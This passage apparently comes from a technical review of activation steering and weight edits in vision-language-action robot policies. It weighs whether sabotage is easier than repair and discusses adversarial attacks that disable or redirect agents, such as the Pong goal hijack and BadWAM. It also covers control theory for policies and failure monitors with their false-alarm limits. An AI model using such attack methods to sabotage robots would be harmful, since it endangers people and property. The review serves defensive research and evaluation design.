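Applying the matrices one after another made the agent visit colours in orders that did not occur in training. The edits worked best near the middle of the network, although a probe could still read the destination from the last layers. By those layers, the network has probably converted much of the information about the destination into a specific movement.

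The next experiment used no colour labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned from demonstrations to generate its own matrices and to decide when to replace one with another. During this stage, it had access to the later steps of each demonstration. The replacements coincided closely with changes of destination, although these changes were not labelled.

In the last stage, a new policy learned from reward which edit to use next, without access to the future. It received a reward only if the agent visited every place in the right order. Choosing destinations instead of individual moves makes the search much smaller. For example, if a task takes 60 moves and the agent makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 650,000 attempts. If it instead chooses four destinations in a row at random from eight possibilities, it picks the correct sequence about once in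 4,096 attempts.

Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pretrained models failed to learn within a million episodes, because the initial success rate was about one in a million. Forcing the metacontroller to pick a new edit at every step also prevented learning, which suggests that keeping the same edit for many steps was essential.

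The tasks suited the method unusually well, since Kobayashi and colleagues built them as sequences of destinations and the demonstrations included travel to each one. The researchers caution that the environments were controlled and that the method still needs testing on larger models and tasks. A job such as folding a shirt may not divide as neatly into parts that a network has already learned.

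### Activation shifts produced by reward training

An alternative is to train the whole policy on reward and then examine what changed inside it. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for π0.5 and two versions of GR00T, each trained first by imitation and then on reward in simulation.

In π0.5, much of the improvement was in a part of the network that receives only the number of the current refinement pass. These "timestep modules" output three vectors for each half-layer: a scale s, a shift b and a gate g. The layer's input becomes

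(1 + s) × normalised h + b

and g controls how much of the layer's output to add back to h. The shift b therefore acts as a steering vector, and none of the three vectors depends on the image, the instruction or the progress of the task.

Oh and colleagues took the reward-trained models and restored either the timestep modules or the attention and feed-forward layers to their earlier weights.

| Model and benchmark | Before reward training | After | Only timestep modules keep their training | Only the other layers keep their training |
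|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| GR00T N1.6, one LIBERO group | 75.6% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

For π0.5, the timestep modules alone kept between 84% and all of the gain. Supplying the new scales, shifts and gates while the policy runs would have the same effect without changing any weights. With five refinement passes, 18 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, that would take about 553,000 numbers, far more than a single steering vector, but the edit would still be fixed regardless of the scene. Such an edit could raise success on ManiSkill from 42% to 87.5%, which strongly suggests that the imitation-trained network already had most of the necessary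 skills.

The GR00T results don't fit this account as well. In N1.5, neither part kept much of the gain by itself, while in N1.6 either part was enough. Oh and colleagues conclude that timestep modules hold a disproportionate share of what the policy learns from reward, but their evidence is much stronger for π0.5 than for GR00T.

The changes to the timestep modules were also simple, in that keeping only the four strongest directions of change in each weight matrix preserved most of π0.5's improvement. Further imitation training that used only the same few refinement passes produced similarly simple changes, so the simplicity doesn't seem to come from the reward.

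The shift changed direction more than the other two vectors. Oh and colleagues subtracted its value before reward training from its value afterwards, and used the difference as a steering direction. They first measured how far, on average, the activations of successful runs lie along this direction. While the robot works, their method edits an activation only if a probe indicates that it has departed from this average, and moves it no further than the average.

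Steering in this way raised the success rates of policies that had already trained on reward by 2.0 to 4.0 points on five benchmarks, while random directions made little difference or did slightly worse. Every steered and unsteered rate is a multiple of 1/150, so if each comes from 150 episodes, the gains amount to between three and six additional successes. None of these gains would be convincing alone, but the fact that all five are positive is encouraging. Oh and colleagues report similar gains from steering versions of these policies that had not yet trained on reward. The method still requires reward training, because the direction can't be obtained until that training is complete.

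### What the edits cost compared with fine-tuning

PGS does not need less data than fine-tuning. In the gridworld, both methods learned from the same 20 rollouts. PGS used one update and fine-tuning used three, but in chess, fine-tuning did just as well after one. The clearest saving is in storage, since PGS stores 1,152 numbers for the chess tactics and fine-tuning stores 663,552. Even the larger set is less than 3 megabytes at four bytes per number, so the saving matters mainly to someone who keeps many variants or works with very small hardware. An operator can also scale or undo fine-tuning by storing the difference between the old and new weights.

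The learned editors require much more experience than a fixed vector.

| Method | What it learns from | Access to the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| PGS, gridworld | 20 recorded rollouts, or two demonstrations | Gradients from the action back to h |
| ZPRL, physical arms | Demonstrations, then 330 to 1,350 robot runs per task | Read and replace the features used to generate actions |
| CLAE | Recorded activations, then practice in simulation | Read and replace one layer's activations |
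| Internal RL | Demonstrations, then practice in simulation | Read and change activations partway through the network; gradients to train the metacontroller |
| Shift directions | A completed round of reward training | Weights before and after training; read and change activations |

For ZPRL, the practice runs took between 3.5 and 12.5 hours per task, compared with 1 to 2.5 hours to collect the original demonstrations.

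Freezing the original weights may still protect skills that fine-tuning would damage. In the formation task, Das and colleagues gave CLAE and fine-tuning the same amount of practice. Fine-tuning reduced the formation error from 0.280 to 0.199, but the share of robots that reached their goals safely fell from 99.7% to 89.0%. CLAE reduced the error to 0.086 and kept that share at 99.4%. The fine-tuned policy was measured at the end of training but had performed better earlier, so stopping sooner would have narrowed the gap. If it kept its original inputs, it also received information about only the two nearest neighbours, while the steering policy received information about all three teammates.

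Das and colleagues also object to fine-tuning because a policy with new weights needs new safety tests. But an edited policy needs them too, because the robot flies differently even though the weights are unchanged. With a learned editor, the tests have to cover both networks and how they interact.

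## Whether failure is easier to induce than success

An attempt to improve a policy can easily damage it. For example, fine-tuning the quadrotors to fly in better formation caused fewer of them to reach their goals. A saboteur seems much less likely to improve a policy by accident. The general claim is that, given the same access, data and edit size, more edits lower the success rate than raise it.

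To test whether failure is easier to induce than success, an experimenter could fix the policy, the tasks, the intervention site and the length of the edit, then draw many directions at random. Failure is easier to induce in this sense if more of the directions lower success by at least five percentage points than raise it by at least five. This test doesn't measure how quickly a search could find either kind of edit, because harmful edits could be rare and still easy to find by following the gradient.

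The lander, gridworld and Pong policies discussed below learned by reinforcement learning, and the robot policies mainly by imitation.

### Reasons to expect an asymmetry

Random actions fail because few action sequences complete a task, but this scarcity does not explain the effect of random edits to h. An agent that chooses among four actions for 200 steps has 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible sequences, and nearly all of them would crash a lander. After an edit, however, the rest of the network still turns h into actions, and it has learned to produce useful ones. In Lei and colleagues' tests, a random direction barely changed π0.5's success rate, whereas random motor commands would presumably have brought it close to zero.

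A saboteur also doesn't need to know the task, because any edit that changes the actions enough will cause failure, whether the robot is supposed to pour coffee or open a drawer. Even edits that aren't meant to be harmful can have this effect. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction preserved 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero.

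OpenVLA builds each action from seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can change which value it picks. The failed robots usually stopped moving, and because the camera image then stayed the same, nothing prompted them to start again. Under the same procedure, π0.5 kept a success rate above 95% at every layer tested, so not all robot policies are this fragile. The 99.9% figure may also understate the change if a few very large activations account for most of the variance.

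A repair has to fit the current situation, but sabotage usually does not. For example, a robot that has picked up the wrong bottle must put it down before it can fetch the right one. *ReSteer* (2026) found that robot policies had more difficulty switching to a new instruction later in a run, when the robot had often already grasped or touched something. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a revised instruction lowered robot policies' performance by 9.4 points more when it arrived partway through a task. That is an average over a small exploratory sample, and the effect was not significant for any single policy.

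The network may also lack the skill a repair requires. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of the robot policy π0.5 and to a limited number of simulator runs. In its best session, the language model changed 65 of the 257,152 token embeddings, and success on reworded instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. Before the edit, the robot could already turn on a stove but picked up a plate when the instruction described the stove in unfamiliar words. In 13 further sessions, which covered another policy and other benchmarks, the language model rejected 12 of its own final edits, and the one it kept brought no significant improvement.

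*Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Its method raised π0's average success rate on eight physical tasks from 5% to 55%, including six tasks on which π0 had never succeeded without help. However, the method corrects the process that turns random noise into actions and does not edit a hidden representation. The correction may supply some of the missing skill, as the second policy did for the quadrotors that learned to avoid cameras.

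Finally, a good policy has little room to improve. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy succeeded 71.4% of the time without steering. A strong fixed edit meant to change the arm's height reduced this to 27.4%, and one meant to change its speed reduced it to 1.8%. When a controller adjusted the strength during the run, success stayed between 71% and 76%. The largest loss was therefore about 70 points and the largest gain about 5, but no edit could have gained more than 29. A policy that starts at 5% could lose at most 5 points and gain up to 95.

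### A task of 200 steps

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, every step must go right, and errors are independent. A policy that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the task with a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. At 99% per step, the probability is only 13%. An edit that causes this drop adds about one mistake every 110 steps, which would be hard to notice in a short test, but the policy would then fail at most of its attempts to complete the task.

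This example doesn't establish that failure is easier to induce than success, because it includes a tenfold increase in errors but no corresponding decrease. It would be fairer to compare doubling the error rate with halving it.

| Reliability per step | Success rate | Success if errors halve | Success if errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.65% | 50% | 70% | 25% |
| 99% | 13% | 37% | 2% |

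The good policy loses 15 points when its errors double and gains 8 or 9 when they halve. The poor policy gains about twice as much as it loses. At a success rate of 50%, the two effects are nearly equal. Because the task is long, small changes in reliability have a large effect on success in both directions. An asymmetry at 50% would require edits that double the error rate to be more common than edits that halve it, which the calculation does not test.

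### Tasks that allow recovery

The calculation also fails if the robot can correct its mistakes. Suppose that grasping a cup takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the robot can make ten attempts within the 200 steps. At 99% reliability per step, each attempt succeeds 82% of the time, and the robot almost certainly gets the cup. At 95%, each attempt succeeds only 36% of the time, but the robot still gets the cup in 99% of runs. Even at 90%, it gets the cup in 73% of runs. Without recovery, a policy with 90% reliability per step would complete all 200 steps correctly in less than one in a billion runs.

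Robot policies seem to recover from many disturbances. In *CALVIN-MAX*, a push on the arm lowered the success of ten policies by an average of 4.2 points on the affected instruction, and the timing of the push made no clear difference. When a block slipped from the gripper, success fell by 4.9 points, so the policies could still succeed after a step went wrong.

However, a push happens once, while a steering vector usually acts at every step, including while the robot tries to recover. At 50% reliability per step, an attempt at the cup would succeed about once in a million times, so ten attempts would hardly help. Recovery therefore protects a policy much better against brief or weak interventions than against strong, constant ones. It also doesn't help a robot that has stopped moving, as OpenVLA did.

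### Small edits and large ones

The size of the edit may decide whether there is an asymmetry at all. Let J(δ) be the success rate when an intervener adds the vector δ to h at every step. If J is smooth, then for a small edit

J(δ) ≈ J(0) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the success rate and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Reversing δ reverses the sign of g · δ. If this were the only term that mattered, every harmful direction would have an equally helpful opposite, and L would equal R. The last term, which describes curvature, is the same for δ and −δ, so any asymmetry has to come from it or from the still higher terms that the approximation leaves out.

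Suppose that an edit of strength α in some direction changes the success rate by 10α − 5α² percentage points. At α = 0.1, the edit gains 0.95 points and its opposite loses 1.05. At α = 1, the edit gains 5 points and its opposite loses 15. At α = 2, the edit gains nothing, while its opposite loses 40 points. A small edit therefore helps about as much as its opposite hurts, but the harm outweighs the gain as the strength increases. Similarly, Hong and colleagues' vector for Cosmos Policy helped under image noise at its best strength but made the robot fail every time at twice that strength.

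The gradient g also depends on what the policy was trained for. A constant edit to a feed-forward policy acts like a change of bias, so if reinforcement learning has fully optimised the biases for a task, no small edit of this kind can improve the return on that task. In that case g is zero, and the effect of the edit depends on curvature. If the task changes, g is generally no longer zero. Imitation learning minimises the policy's difference from the demonstrations rather than its failure rate, so a small edit may still reduce failures even on familiar tasks.

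This may help explain why developers have found large repairs on changed tasks, as with RoboIRS, or in partly trained policies, as with COAST on LIBERO, but only small ones in policies already trained on reward.

### What random edits do

Random edits are the most direct test of whether failure is easier to induce than success, and so far they provide little evidence that it is. Zhang and colleagues moved the same 65 word vectors by the same distances as the language model had, but in random directions. Of 765 test runs, 7 changed from failure to success and 12 from success to failure, excluding 3 software errors. This difference could easily be due to chance.

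The unedited policy had 660 successes and 105 failures. Excluding software errors, the random edit broke 1.8% of the successes and repaired 6.7% of the failures. A failure was therefore more likely to change than a success, but total successes still fell because there were far more of them to lose. A high starting success rate can thus make a policy look easy to break. Many of the failures may have been close calls that any small change could reverse, so the higher repair rate does not mean that random edits are good at repairs.

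*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* also reports a nearly even result. A gate with random directions raised GR00T N1.5's success on three of seven kitchen tasks, lowered it on three and left one unchanged. Even at the gate's best settings, average success was 58%, compared with 59% without steering.

Deliberate interventions have also moved policies by similar amounts in both directions. The lander's returns changed about as much when the planner caused failures as when it prevented them. In the gridworld, Poupart and colleagues' vector pushed the policy towards one route about as strongly as its opposite pushed it towards the other. That experiment tested redirection rather than success or failure, but it shows that a policy with no strong preference can be about equally easy to push either way.

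Steering may be easier in one direction because the policy already tends that way. *DiMaS* (2026) found that steering could slow or lower a robot arm more easily than it could speed up or raise it. It suggests that successful robots already slow down and lower the arm to grasp an object, so these edits strengthen an existing tendency. By the same reasoning, an edit that made a clumsy policy more careful might be easier to find than one that made it reckless.

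The clearest evidence that attempts to improve a policy often harm it comes from changes to the weights. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on the same 15 rollouts per task used to compute conceptors. Average success fell in five of the six combinations of policy and benchmark, by 3 to 16 points. Some of these drops may be noise, and fine-tuning changes far more numbers than a steering vector does. Still, the results suggest that trying to improve a policy with data from the right tasks does not ensure that it gets better.

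### Arbitrary failure and chosen failure

A saboteur who only wants a delivery robot to fail can accept any outcome except delivery. One who wants the parcel taken to a different address has to get the robot through streets and doors, just as its owner does. The owner would count this as a failure, but it may take as much precision as a successful delivery.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, tested whether an attacker could make trained agents pursue a new goal in the video game Pong. The eight victims were DQN agents that had learned to win. The new goal was to hit the central fifth of the opponent's side with the ball, whether or not this won the point. A second network added a small disturbance to the screen images the victims received at each step, and the victims then did as well at the new goal as agents trained for it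 from scratch.

To achieve this, Tretschk and colleagues needed gradients through the victim, and they had to train the second network in the game much as they had trained the victims. The attack that Huang and colleagues used to lower Atari scores needed only a gradient for each screen and no training in the game. In this comparison, inducing arbitrary failure took much less effort than inducing a chosen failure, which took roughly as much as learning a new skill.

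Tretschk and colleagues also tried to avoid training a new attack network for each victim. They took agents that had already learned the new goal and used gradients to push the victim toward those agents' actions. Five of the victims took the desired action 86–95% of the time and did about as well at the new goal as under the trained attack. The three victims that had trained for longest took the desired action only 49–61% of the time and scored much lower on the new goal. Controlling half of an agent's actions would probably be enough to make it lose, but it was not enough to make these three victims do well at the new goal.

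Some chosen failures are easy to induce, however. A saboteur could make a robot running OpenVLA stand still with a small reconstruction error. The difficulty of inducing either failure or success depends on how narrow the target behaviour is. If a robot's task is to stay out of a small area on the floor, most behaviour counts as success, so making it enter that area is harder than making it stay out.

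Inducing failure would be especially easy if one harmful edit worked on every task. According to the COAST abstract, failures have much in common across tasks, while successes are specific to each task. But where Miao and colleagues describe the activations themselves, they report the opposite, with successes clustered together and failures spread over task-specific regions. They also found that a conceptor from one task tended to improve performance on another task more when the two tasks' failures varied in similar directions, with correlations of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa. This result concerns repairs. They warn that someone could build a conceptor that steers toward failure, but they did not test one.

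### Why published results do not settle the question

Attempts to induce failure have so far produced larger changes than attempts to induce success, but part of the difference comes from how well each policy performed beforehand. The last column of the table gives each change as a share of the largest possible change.

| Intervention | Success before | Success after | Share of possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
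| BadWAM's attack on a world-action model | 96.5% | 43.1% | 55% of successes lost |
| Strong fixed edit to arm speed | 71.4% | 1.8% | 97% of successes lost |
| RoboIRS on π0.5 | 44.4% | 66.2% | 39% of failures removed |
| Edit to 65 word vectors in π0.5 | 86.3% | 92.0% | 42% of failures removed |
| *Proxy Policy Steering* on π0 | 5% | 55% | 53% of failures removed |

By this measure, the BadWAM attack and the repairs look much more alike, but the measure cannot correct for differences in method. BadWAM computes a new disturbance each time the robot replans, RoboIRS relies on fixed vectors and extensive tuning, and the arm-speed edit was not meant to make the robot fail.

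Attack and repair studies also chose different tasks, each favoring those where its own kind of intervention could make a large difference. An attack is most impressive against a policy that rarely fails, so researchers tend to demonstrate attacks on tasks the robot does well. Repairs need tasks that the policy often fails. Lei and colleagues left out tasks that π0.5 almost never or almost always completed, and *Proxy Policy Steering* chose tasks that the original policy rarely completed.

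### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would test one policy on tasks that each have a success rate of about 50%, so that the policy has about equal room to improve and get worse on every task. An average of 50% across tasks would not be enough, because it could come from a mix of tasks that always succeed and tasks that always fail.

The experimenter would choose a few intervention sites beforehand, along with edit lengths such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the length of h. At each length, they would test perhaps 100 random directions to estimate L and R. With 150 rollouts per direction, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. If none of the directions had any effect, fewer than one in 100 would appear to lower success by 10 points or more, and the same is true of increases. A threshold of 5 points would require more rollouts per direction. Testing one length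 at one site would take 15,000 rollouts, far fewer than the 420,000 that Grant and colleagues ran.

Deliberate edits need a separate comparison. Three teams would receive the same recordings, access and number of rollouts for tuning. One would try to make the policy fail, another to make it succeed more often, and the third to make it complete a different task named in advance. They should use the same search method with different objectives, since otherwise the results might reflect differences between the methods. With COAST, for example, swapping the success and failure conceptors would produce a matching attack with no new data.

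The final tests would use new starting positions and run the edited and unedited policies from the same ones. The three outcomes need separate scores:

| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Disabling | Runs that would have succeeded, but now complete neither the original task nor the substitute |
| Redirecting | Runs that complete the substitute task from varied starting positions, beyond the rate without an edit |
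| Repairing | Runs that would have failed, but now complete the original task |

The unedited policy should also run twice from each position. Small differences in noise can turn a failure into a success or the reverse, and without this check the experimenter would count some of these changes as effects of the edit. Including both tasks that allow several attempts and tasks that allow only one would help show how much of any asymmetry depends on recovery.

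Zhang and colleagues' word-vector experiment already has several of these features. They paired the runs, withheld the test instructions from the language model, and compared the chosen edit with a random one of the same size at the same sites. The chosen edit repaired 48 failures and broke 4 successes, while the random edit repaired 7 and broke 15. The language model edited weights, but a word's vector is what enters the first layer when that word appears in the instruction, so changing it is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the hidden representation at that word.

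One of the other sessions was close to the right starting point. It changed 20 word vectors, and the unedited policy succeeded on 52.8% of the 125 test instructions that contained those words. The edit turned 18 of the 59 failures into successes and 5 of the 66 successes into failures. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one random edit, for the 65-vector session, and the language model's edits were always intended to help the robot succeed. Instructing the model to make the robot fail, with the same tools and number of simulator runs, would complete the comparison.

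## What interventions show about the controllability of deployed policies

GPT-6 Astra's edit to π0.5's word vectors turned far more failed runs into successes than successes into failures, but it didn't let anyone choose what the robot would do in a particular run. Changing a policy's behaviour is easily confused with controlling it, and control engineers have definitions that help distinguish the two. The policies discussed below learned mainly by imitation.

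### Observability and controllability

Control theory describes a system by its state, the inputs an operator can apply and the outputs that sensors measure. The system is *controllable* if an operator can move it from any starting state to any target state with a finite sequence of inputs. It is *observable* if an operator can work out its starting state from a finite record of inputs and outputs.

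Consider a cart with position p and velocity v, whose motor adds u to the velocity at each step:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

If the cart is at rest at position 0, inputs of +3 and −3 leave it at rest at position 3. The right two inputs can bring it to any other combination of position and velocity, so the cart is controllable. A position sensor also makes it observable, because the difference between two successive positions is the velocity. With only a speedometer, the cart would still be controllable but not observable, since the readings would be the same wherever it started. A cart with a position sensor and a disconnected motor would be observable but not controllable.

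In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer and colleagues adapt observability and controllability to vision-language-action models (VLAs). A *feature* is any measurable property of a run, such as how high the arm lifts an object or which object it picks up. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function can compute it from that layer's activations for every input. It is controllable to a target range if a single rule for editing those activations brings it into that range for every input.

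This definition is stricter than the classical one because one rule has to work for all inputs, but more lenient because it concerns one target range instead of every possible target. A feature may therefore be controllable in only one direction. When Buurmeijer and colleagues applied Häon and colleagues' word-based edits to π0.5, the arm kept its lift below 10 cm in about 74% of runs, but the edits never made it lift above 20 cm when that was the aim. Neither property holds exactly in practice, so the team reports how often each one holds.

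### An observer and a controller for robot policies

The observer is a linear function of x, the average activation over all tokens in a layer:

r = w · x + b

The controller does nothing if the reading r is already in the target range. If r is below the lower limit, the controller adds the same vector to every token:

u = (r_min − r) w/‖w‖²

This is the smallest edit that brings the reading up to the limit. A matching formula lowers readings that are too high.

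Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the target range is 5 to 8. A reading of 2 is 3 below the range, so the edit is 3 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.36, 0.48). This raises the reading by 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.48 = 3. A reading of 6 needs no edit. WA-LQR also scales its correction to the error.

The formula guarantees the reading but not the robot's behaviour, so Buurmeijer and colleagues tested π0.5 in a closed loop. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot behaved as intended. The bottle test was run in simulation, with 100 runs per method, and the other tests used a physical arm, with 50 runs per method.

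| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Word-based edit | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

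The physical robot arm grasped the object it chose under every method, so the edits changed its choices without visibly harming its skill. The team did not test whether it could then complete the blender or oven task.

The robot made fifty correct choices in a row, but a robot that chose the fork 6% of the time would do the same about one time in 20. Buurmeijer and colleagues say their method does not guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters on the robot's motor commands.

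Such a filter may be enough for simple physical limits. The controller kept the lift within the required limits much more often than the unsteered policy, while task success stayed high. Clipping the motor commands also worked well without access to activations, although the lower limit needed a 4 cm safety margin. Generating 100 plans for each decision and picking the one that best met the limit satisfied the limits in fewer than 10% of runs. It also increased computing time by 583%, while the controller increased it by about 1%. Editing activations is more useful for choices, such as banana or fork, that a limit on height or speed cannot express.

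### Features that can be read but not written

An accurate observer does not guarantee a working controller, as the Craftax probes showed. For example, suppose a policy copies the distance to a cup, d, into two hidden units and sets the arm's speed from only one of them:

h₁ = d, h₂ = d
speed = 0.5 × h₂

When the distance d is 4, the arm moves at speed 2. A probe that reads h₁ recovers the distance perfectly. Writing 10 into h₁ changes the probe's reading to 10, but the arm still moves at speed 2. Writing 10 into h₂ raises the speed to 5. A probe that averages h₁ and h₂ would be equally accurate, but an edit along its weights would change the speed.

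*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model, where editing features that a probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found a similar case in π0.5. They trained a linear probe to predict how much of a run remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at completion, and it explained 95% of the variance. They then edited the activations so that the probe registered 0.2 more progress. Probes at later layers registered no change, and the planned actions were not close to the demonstration's actions at that later point.

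Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength. The test was also demanding, because the camera still showed the arm in its old position, and a good policy would respond to the camera image. The edit's failure therefore does not show that π0.5 makes no use of progress.

The probe also depended less on the task than its accuracy suggests. When the team named a different object in the instruction, its output hardly changed, so it was probably relying on the images alone. A probe trained on altered instructions did respond to them, but explained only 33% of the variance. Even the instruction did not reliably control this policy. In a separate test, the team changed the name of the fruit the robot should pick up, and it reached for the original fruit in all ten runs.

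### From a successful edit to an operator in control

If editing a policy's activations changes its behaviour, the behaviour must depend on those activations, but it doesn't follow that whoever can edit them can control the policy. For control, the edit must also have a predictable effect in new situations, leave other behaviour intact, act in time and keep working after the policy is retrained. The operator must also know when to use it.

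The result of an edit is hard to predict because the same change in movement can have opposite effects in different places. An edit that moves a gripper 2 cm to the right brings it closer to a cup on its right but farther from a cup on its left. Jeong, Choi and colleagues therefore let the steering direction depend on the robot's state in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They prove that, under idealised conditions, a representation can exist from which a linear function predicts a physical quantity after any planned sequence of actions. A trained network is not guaranteed to have such a representation, but linear probing and steering were competitive with more flexible methods in OpenVLA-OFT.

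Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller adjusts the size and sign of its edit, but always along the same line. On the physical arm, they fitted the observers to the same 50 unsteered runs that served as the baseline, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar scenes. Lei and colleagues had to choose the sign of each vector by trial, which is another reason for caution.

Experimenters can easily miss side effects if they measure only the intended change. Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, edited DualVLN, a policy that guides a robot through buildings by following written directions. They strengthened units associated with "forward" and suppressed units associated with "turn". Forward moves increased by 3.2% and left turns fell by 19.3%, but right turns fell by only 0.8%. The test covered five episodes,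 so the imbalance may be chance. If it is real, an operator who meant to discourage all turning would mainly reduce left turns. Finding such effects requires testing the edited policy on routes and tasks unrelated to the edit.

An edit can also come too late, since later interventions cannot undo a choice the robot has already made, as Buurmeijer and colleagues point out. Planning actions in batches adds to the delay. In simulated tests in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a robot carried out eight actions at 20 per second before planning again. An edit that arrived just after planning would have no effect for up to 0.4 seconds, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 20 cm. If an operator took a second to react, the hand would travel another 50 cm. On the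 team's physical robot, the planning delay was at most 0.12 seconds.

Retraining could break an edit without visibly changing the policy's behavior. If an update swapped two hidden units along with all their connections, the network would produce the same actions, but a steering vector designed for the first unit would now change the second. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so it probably rearranges the network much less. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues found that DualVLN still had units associated with "forward", "left" and "right" from the vision-language model it was built on, even though it had learned to output arrow symbols instead of these words. They did not directly test whether a steering vector from the old network works in the new one. Until someone runs that test on a given policy, its owner should refit and retest every edit after an update. That could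 take a lot of work for a method such as RoboIRS, which needs many tuning runs.

### An operator who steers after a failure

Oliveira Makowski and colleagues also tested steering with a human operator on a real robot. The robot ran AwareVLN, a navigation policy that can either write out its reasoning before it moves or choose a move directly. In simulation, AwareVLN reasoned in 12% of decisions with the type of camera it had trained on, but in only 3% with a low fisheye camera like the robot's.

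Researchers made a policy reason more often by adding a vector to its activations at one layer, only for the first word of its output. The vector was the mean difference between the policy's activations when it reasoned and when it acted directly. Adding the vector at a strength of 1 raised the share of decisions with reasoning to 55%, and a strength of 4 raised it to 100%. Random vectors had no such effect.

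The real-world trials covered eight scenes and 12 instructions. The robot first ran without steering. If it took a wrong turn without correcting itself, or got stuck in a loop, the operator switched on the steering vector at a strength of 3. The success rate was 37.2% without steering and 74.4% with it. These percentages fit 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded 16 times on its own and 16 of the other 27 times with steering.

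This comparison exaggerates the effect of the vector. The operator steered only after a failure, which gave failed runs a second chance and put no successful run at risk, so the success rate could only rise. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues do not report how often the robot would have recovered if the operator had let it continue. A robot stuck in a loop might rarely escape, but one that had taken a wrong turn might eventually correct its course. Randomly choosing whether to steer or wait after each failure would measure the vector's contribution.

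Still, the vector came from a simulation with a different camera and appears to have worked on a real robot, which is some evidence that an edit can carry over to new conditions. The operator could also wait for a failure before steering, because a robot that has gone down the wrong corridor can usually turn around. Waiting would not work for failures that can't be undone, such as dropping a glass. The system also relied on the operator's judgement, and the team says that triggering the steering automatically needs more research.

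The written reasoning of a vision-language-action (VLA) model is weak evidence of control on its own, because the model's action can change while its reasoning stays the same. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,181 ordinary driving clips. In 36.9% of them, the model gave a rationale that it also gave in another clip where it did the opposite, stopping in one and continuing in the other.

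### Predicting failure from activations

An automatic trigger only needs to read activations, so a feature may be useful even if it cannot be used to steer the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned their progress probe into a monitor by comparing its estimate with the time elapsed. If a task usually takes 20 seconds and the robot seems only a fifth of the way through after 12 seconds, it has probably stalled.

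The progress monitor was tested on runs in which noise, blur, colour shifts or obstructions disturbed the camera images partway through. On tasks new to the policy, it separated disturbed from normal runs with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.92 for the best version of SAFE, a monitor that learns from labelled examples of both. But on kinds of disturbance that SAFE had not trained on, the progress monitor did better, with 0.96 against 0.89. It may raise a false alarm when a robot is working slowly but correctly.

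Podolinsky and colleagues measured how many false alarms an operator should expect from VLA-TuG, which can't be worked out from an AUC. VLA-TuG is a small recurrent network that reads a VLA's activations and outputs a failure score at each planning step. They trained it on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn warning signs instead of consequences. Another AI model labelled the moment of failure from video.

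VLA-TuG raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. The threshold is chosen with a statistical test so that, with 90% confidence, false alarms occur in at most a set share of successful runs and at least a set share of failures are detected in time. If no threshold meets both requirements, the method does not set one. The team repeated the procedure 14 times with different tasks held out. The percentages below are averages over the repetitions that produced a threshold.

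| Limit on false alarms | Threshold found | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 39.2% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

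These figures probably overstate the monitor's performance, because they leave out the repetitions in which it could not meet the requirements. The guarantee also applies only to tasks like those used to set the threshold. On new tasks, the average false-alarm rate exceeded the 50% limit.

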